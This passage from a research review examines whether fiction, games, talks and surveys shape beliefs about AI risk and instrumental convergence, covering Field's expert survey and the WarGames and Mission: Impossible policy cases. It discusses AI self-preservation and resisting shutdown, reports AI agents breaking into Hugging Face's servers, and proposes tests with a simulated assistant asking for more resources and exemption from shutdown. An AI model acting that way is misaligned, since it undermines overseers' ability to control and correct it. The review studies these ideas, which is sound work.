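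The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from the pressure of answering the same question again after hearing a speaker with a known opinion. The answers were anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and beforehand was ten times as worried as the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey. Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Attendees reported their previous knowledge only after the event, when someone surprised by the talk might have felt they had known very little. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience selected itself and may have felt social pressure.

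A real incident may persuade people who are not persuaded by experts' warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the consultancy held in July and August 2026. The first round's script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second round's script described the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about, and catastrophic risks suddenly seemed plausible to them. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*.

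The warning Engagious tested reminded people of films, but they believed it anyway, apparently because it described something that had happened. Vicsek and Pinter feared the opposite after their interviews in Budapest, where students treated robot uprisings as exaggeration. But Engagious gives no figures, changed other parts of the script between rounds, and had itself put the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood" into the second script.

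### How large are the effects?

The researchers used different scales, but we can express each shift as a percentage of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a shift of 0.28 points is 7% of the 4-point range.

| What people saw or heard | Compared with | People | What they rated | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening text about AI | Hopeful text | 994 | Support for AI | −4.5% |
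| Film with a helpful robot | Film without robots | 56 | How clear their idea of such robots was | +25% |
| Film with a helpful robot | Film without robots | 56 | Willingness to use one | +4%, may be chance |
| Hunger Games passage and scenes | Nothing | 550 | Whether armed rebellion is justified | +7% |
| Headlines about extinction | No headlines | 7,800 in four groups | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +6% to +7% |
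| Talk and discussion about extinction | Themselves beforehand | 89 | Probability of catastrophe | +6% |

No measure moved by more than 7% of the scale, except how clear people felt their ideas were. The comparison is rough, since people who start in the middle of a scale are easier to move than people near the end. An average can also hide very different reactions. At Harvard, a minority changed their answers a lot and most didn't change them. Still, five headlines shifted opinion about as much as an hour of live discussion, and fiction has no obvious advantage over non-fiction.

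Almost all of these measurements came minutes after the treatment, so they can't show what happens to someone who sees a film about AI every few months for thirty years. Cultivation theory is about that kind of repeated exposure. A small shift could fade by the next morning, or many small shifts could add up.

### Does video persuade more than text?

*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a political science study, tested whether video affects people's emotions and foreign policy preferences more than text does. It compared four ways of presenting a scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the same kind of text without images, and a short summary. The video did about as well as the plain long text and slightly worse than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the strongest effect. All three long versions had larger effects than the summary.

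So length and detail seem to matter more than video, at least when the video is AI-generated. A Hollywood film with good actors might do better. The result suggests that Bingaman and colleagues' experiment was a weak test of the effect a story can have, because it used only a single sentence and a few pictures.

Taking part in a story may matter more than seeing it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with an AI that suggested the next few words. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a fixed story by an expert, and another used the same writing tool to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting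 a celebrity.

In both experiments, writing about themselves made people feel the danger was closer to their own lives, by a little over a third of a standard deviation compared with the fixed story. The effect on policy views varied much more. For satellites, it was 0.54 standard deviations compared with the fixed story and 0.67 compared with irrelevant writing. For science funding, it was 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 could be chance. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the topic. The same pattern appeared at Harvard, but these experiments had control groups.

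Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that the change in people's views was associated mainly with how close the danger felt, and much less with how absorbed they were. Appel and colleagues found that absorption made no difference to their results. Neither finding fits well with the idea that stories persuade through absorption, or "transportation", although neither team assigned absorption at random.

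A game also makes people take part, but Universal Paperclips puts them in the role of the AI and hardly shows the AI's human victims. It might teach players how the AI reasons without making the danger feel any closer to their own lives. A study that measured only worry would then find no effect, even though the players had learned something.

### The missing test

Nobody seems to have tested whether people understand instrumental convergence better after playing a game or following a story. The experiments above measured attitudes, estimates of risk or people's confidence in their own understanding.

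A good test would randomly assign people to five groups. One would play Universal Paperclips for an hour, from a saved game up to the release of the drones, and another would play Cookie Clicker for the same length of time. A third would read a story that follows an AI's reasoning, such as the one about Clippy, and a fourth would read an unrelated story. The fifth would read a one-page explanation with no plot, using examples such as plane tickets and off switches. If people learned as much from the explanation as from Universal Paperclips, the game's only advantage would be that more people want to play it.

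All participants would then read eight short cases about AIs with jobs that none of the games or texts had mentioned. In four, resisting shutdown would help the AI finish its job, for example because it is only halfway through cataloging a library. In the other four, resisting would not help, because the catalog is complete or because the AI's goal includes stopping when the staff ask. For each case, participants would say whether an AI that cared only about its stated goal would have a reason to resist. Their score would be the percentage of "yes" answers in the first four cases minus the percentage in the other four.

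This score distinguishes understanding from fear. If a frightening story led people to answer "yes" 70% of the time in both kinds of case, they would score 70 − 70 = 0, the same as if they had guessed. If players of Universal Paperclips answered "yes" in 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second, they would score 80 − 30 = 50.

Participants should also explain their answers in their own words. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), a study of a game about how AI generates images, scores such explanations 1 for an accurate understanding, 0 for none and −1 for a flawed one. Scoring none and flawed separately is useful here because a film could give viewers who had no idea why AIs resist shutdown a wrong one.

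Paying people for accurate predictions would give them a reason to think carefully. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people earned about ten cents each time they predicted a chatbot's average choice to within 10%. The two doors from the beginning of this report would suit this method, because the right answer is known. Researchers could program a thousand simple agents with random goals and ask people how many would choose the door with three outcomes over the door with one. The answer is about 750 if both doors are free, and it falls as the price of the three-outcome door rises. People who understood the argument would lower their estimates as the price rose, while people who had learned only that AIs grab whatever they can would answer "nearly all of them" every time.

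The groups would have to be much larger than Appel and colleagues' groups of under 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d² people

By this formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 requires 392 people per group, or 1,960 across five groups. If a fifth of them did not return for a second test two weeks later, the researchers would need to start with 2,450. The formula also shows that a study with 28 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 or more.

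Questions before the game could reveal the study's purpose, so only half of each group should get them. The researchers should still count people who find the games dull and stop playing in their original group, because comparing only those who finished would again let people's own choices determine who is compared.

People who give good answers on paper might also not act on them in real life. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, discuss experiments that simulate future technologies and measure how people behave with them. They accept that such experiments face serious doubts about validity, and suggest that unusually immersive methods may be necessary. The test could therefore end with each participant supervising a simulated AI assistant. The assistant would politely ask for more computers, longer access to accounts and an exemption from the nightly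 shutdown, giving a plausible work-related reason each time, and the participant would decide which requests to grant.

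## What do AI experts know of the idea, and has fiction shaped their views?

For the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence". Most said they knew little or nothing about it, yet about half expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI experts understand the idea.

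### Who answered

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The others were about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from Field's own fellowship program.

About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. The safety group's average answers probably come from just seven people, because every average is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57, for instance, is 11 ÷ 7). Only 87 participants reached the final third of the survey.

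A response rate of 10% is normal for surveys of AI researchers, but Field acknowledges that experts who care about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the average machine learning researcher knows even less about instrumental convergence than these results suggest.

### Had they heard of it?

The experts chose one of five answers about instrumental convergence: they had never heard of it, had heard of it, knew a little, knew a fair amount or knew it well. According to the paper's results section, 21% knew a fair amount or knew it well, 16% knew a little, and 63% chose one of the other two answers. The abstract mistakenly states that only 21% "had heard of" the idea.

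So at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence. The true figure is probably higher, because the 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more. Field doesn't give separate figures for the two lowest answers.

The experts knew some safety terms better than others. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, compared with 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that shares its name with a project in Universal Paperclips. But 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Machine learning is a large field, and its experts often don't know one another's vocabulary. Some of the 63% may also have known the argument without knowing its name.

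That could help explain why 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". If the same people answered both questions, at least 51 − 37 = 14% of them agreed although they hardly knew the term, and the true share is probably larger. These respondents may have worked out for themselves that an AI can't finish its job if it is switched off, or they may have picked up the conclusion from films without the reasoning.

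Field's wording doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Someone who thinks a machine will wake up one day and want to live could agree with the statement, but someone who accepts Bostrom's argument might hesitate over "spontaneously", because in that argument an AI protects itself only after working out that it needs to do so to achieve its goal.

The professions gave surprisingly similar answers to this question. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.35 among academics, 3.36 in industry and 3.71 among safety researchers. They differed much more on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where the averages were 2.93, 2.71 and 1.29. The few safety researchers in the sample stood out more for doubting that people could always turn AIs off than for expecting AIs to want to survive.

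### Tools and agents

Field found that experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that people could always switch AIs off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Experts who held it tended to want AGI sooner, with AGI defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Experts with the opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expected self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

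These clusters group beliefs, not people, so plenty of experts could hold some beliefs from each. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a low bar, since at that threshold one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Among the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a danger can be both real and exaggerated.

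### Does knowing the argument make experts worry?

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The paper's conclusion describes the link between unfamiliarity and skepticism as strong, but for instrumental convergence the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in experts' answers. With about 100 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4.

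The safety researchers alone could have produced most of it. Suppose that knowledge and concern are completely unrelated among all the other experts, and that the safety researchers' familiarity with the term is two standard deviations above everyone else's. (The second figure is a guess.) The published averages put their agreement that the risks are overstated about 1.4 standard deviations below the others', and they make up about 8% of the sample. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

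−0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.4 ≈ −0.21

which is nearly what Field found. People who work on AI safety naturally know its vocabulary, and they would hardly have chosen the job if they thought the risks were overstated. Calculating the correlation for academics alone would show whether there is any link beyond this.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that knowledge causes concern. Someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about it and will eventually come across the term. A third factor could also explain both. For example, a researcher who likes speculating about future technology may enjoy reading Bostrom and also be inclined to take his conclusions seriously. Similarly, people who know the most about astrology probably believe in it more than the rest of us do, but few of us would say we doubt it because we know too little about it.

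Field's reading experiment could have provided better evidence, because it assigned the texts at random. Participants read part of one of four texts:

- an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that summarizes the fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
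- an article from Wired, for comparison, that mentions neither AGI nor extinction

The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the type of text made no significant difference. They rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing. Aschenbrenner's scenario, the closest of the four texts to a story, changed their views no more reliably than the Wired article did.

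Arguments may still affect experts, despite this result. Only about 22 people read each text, and with groups that small, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Asking each person the same questions twice makes it somewhat more sensitive. The reading was also short, and people who have spent years in a field have usually heard some version of the arguments. At the Harvard event, too, the people who said they already knew a great deal changed their estimates least.

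Field also thinks that public discussion often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concerns, such as The Terminator, and that even experts seldom discuss the technical work. This might explain why so many experts hadn't learned the ideas behind the concerns. One participant said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". But Field didn't ask what participants had watched or where they had first heard about AI risk, so this explanation is a guess. An expert could also be unfamiliar with instrumental convergence because no course or project had required it.

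### One worry each

A much larger survey seems to show that researchers worry about other things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI or related subjects. The team, at University College London, invited nearly 100,000 authors by email, and the response rate was 7.6%. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words.

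O'Donovan and colleagues then sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew the categories. "Alignment and control" is a separate one, with 4.0%, although an AI that escapes human control is exactly what many people mean by an existential risk. There are also separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five together come to

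3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12%

That total is an upper limit, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories and some of these worries may have been about something milder. It is still well short of a majority, but larger than any single category.

Respondents also had to name the risk that worried them most. Suppose every researcher thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of filling elections with false news. Many might name false news because it is more likely and would come sooner, so the survey would record little concern about extinction even though they all thought it quite possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, according to Field, roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. That result is consistent with the 3.4%, since most people with such an estimate could still worry most about something else.

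O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities, as the 2023 survey did, treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. That is a reasonable complaint about the precision of the numbers. But an open question that asks for one worry can't replace the numbers, because it doesn't show how seriously researchers take the worries they don't mention.

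Neither survey measures understanding, since a person who wrote "Rogue AI taking over" may have been thinking of Skynet. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

The survey also dates from June and July 2024, although the paper came out in March 2026. When the survey ran, nobody had reported AI agents breaking into another company's servers. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and fewer experts might say so now.

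In the University College London answers, researchers mentioned films as examples of what not to worry about. One was afraid of people misusing fairly "stupid" AI, not of a rogue superintelligence in a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". Another complained that people overhype AI or treat it as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". This resembles what Vicsek and Pinter suspected in Budapest, that people set aside a concern because it sounds like a film. But the team picked these two answers as illustrations, and both researchers may have had good technical reasons for their views.

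### What AI researchers read

To show that a story changed an expert's mind, we would need to know what the expert thought beforehand, a record from the time of what changed, and a reason to think the change wouldn't have happened anyway. A mention of Skynet is not enough. None of the evidence meets all three conditions, though some comes much closer than the rest.

The most direct study of AI researchers is based on interviews with twenty of them in Britain about what they read for pleasure. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, the literary scholar Dillon (2022) describes six ways literature played a part in their work, from choosing a career to thinking about ethics. One researcher had gone into cognitive robotics partly because of Asimov's robot stories, hoping to be a real-life Susan Calvin. Another researcher's team, which worked on network technology, read William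 Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* when it came out. The book didn't give them their research ideas, but it made them want a cooler interface.

Some of the influence was social. A major AI research center had named two of its common areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon points out that a shared taste for science fiction can bring researchers together but also shut others out. Several interviewees said they had to know films such as The Terminator to talk to the public, if only to explain why the films are wrong.

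Dillon is skeptical of grander claims. Fiction very rarely inspires an invention directly, and many accounts of it doing so turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, though people often credit his fiction. His fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, who spent six months trying to design one with scientists at a national laboratory, but failed.

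These interviews are moderately good evidence that fiction affects who goes into AI and how researchers talk to one another, but weak evidence that it affects what researchers believe about AI's dangers. The interviews rely on the researchers' own memories and don't compare keen readers with researchers who read no fiction. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard present the full study, *What AI researchers read*, as a pilot.

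For the dissertation *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled an archive of the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and argues that literature influenced his life and work. Documents can avoid some of the problems of memory, so this is a better way to trace one man's reading, but we can't learn much from Simon's case about the thousands of people who work on AI today.

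### Campaigners and officers

Killer robots from films are obviously useful to people who want to ban autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended major campaign events. She was partly interested in "constitutive" theories, which hold that fiction shapes the terms in which people think about a problem, whether or not it causes any particular decision.

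Campaigners against killer robots have used science fiction in their writing. Carpenter's references include two 2014 posts by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Good Authority describes press coverage of an 87-country meeting on these weapons as full of science fiction references. This is strong evidence that the campaign and the press used science fiction, but weak evidence that it led anyone to join or support the campaign. A campaigner who mentions RoboCop in a headline may have opposed the weapons for years on legal grounds and be using the film only to get attention. In a later experiment by Carpenter and Kevin Young, a reminder of films had no effect on the public as a whole.

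Films could also put people off using AI in the armed forces. *How the myth of 'killer robots' challenges AI integration* (Defense News, 2024) reports one expert's opinion that the Hollywood idea of military AI attacking humanity makes people reluctant to adopt the technology. An expert's assertion is the weakest kind of evidence here, and a soldier may distrust a new system because the last one didn't work rather than because of a film.

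Armed forces also use science fiction deliberately. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that the US Marines were using it to imagine future wars, the Army Cyber Institute was turning possible threats into graphic novels, and military academies were teaching *Ghost Fleet*, a war thriller. These examples show that officers read such stories as part of their work, but not that any officer changed a plan as a result. The institutions also chose stories that fit what they already wanted their officers to think about.

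New America describes a better-documented case of influence, though it involves science fiction writers more than their fiction. Soon after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, the novelists Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven gathered dozens of writers and aerospace professionals to advise on space policy. Reagan took language from their reports for his 1983 speech proposing a shield against nuclear missiles. The shared wording is good evidence that he used the reports. But the reports were policy proposals, and two other science fiction writers, Asimov and Clarke, criticized the shield as technically impossible.

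### Two presidents at Camp David

In 2023, President Joe Biden watched Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning at Camp David. On October 30 he signed an executive order on AI. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's rogue AI, the Entity, "helped inspire" him to sign it.

The source for this is Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him and made a weaker claim. Reed said, in a remark The Independent also quotes, that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about", which suggests he already was. Another report in Fortune (2023) describes months of preparation, in which Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings and he questioned technology executives. Reed's account is fair evidence that the film added to Biden's worries, but it does little to show that the film affected the order. The government had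 plenty of other reasons to write one, and nobody has pointed to a provision that came from the film.

The evidence is strongest for the case of Reagan and *WarGames*. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs what happened from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The film, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into the computer of the North American air defense command, opened on June 3, 1983, and Reagan watched it the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a classified directive on the security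 of government computers.

Kaplan can therefore connect the film to the directive through a question put to an official and the answer he brought back. It is harder to say what would have happened without the film. Vessey could answer so quickly because a small group inside the government had worried about computer break-ins for more than a decade. One of them, the engineer Willis Ware, had described the danger in a 1967 paper. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, was a friend of Ware's and knew that the United States was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. Officials might well have acted eventually, but Ware's warning had not reached the top of the government in sixteen years.

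Ware had also helped with the film. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked him whether a hacker could really reach such a computer by telephone. He said it was possible, because some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home on weekends. Reagan was therefore reacting to an expert's warning in the form of a story, not to a scriptwriter's invention. Vessey could check within a week whether the danger existed, whereas most warnings about AI can't be checked so quickly.

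The Washington Times (2018) argues that the film reinforced Reagan's existing fear of nuclear weapons. The film got his attention, but it didn't settle what the government would do. Congress passed a law to override the directive, which had put the National Security Agency in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's.

*WarGames* also contains a military AI that nearly starts a nuclear war, but in Kaplan's account Reagan asked Vessey about the break-in.
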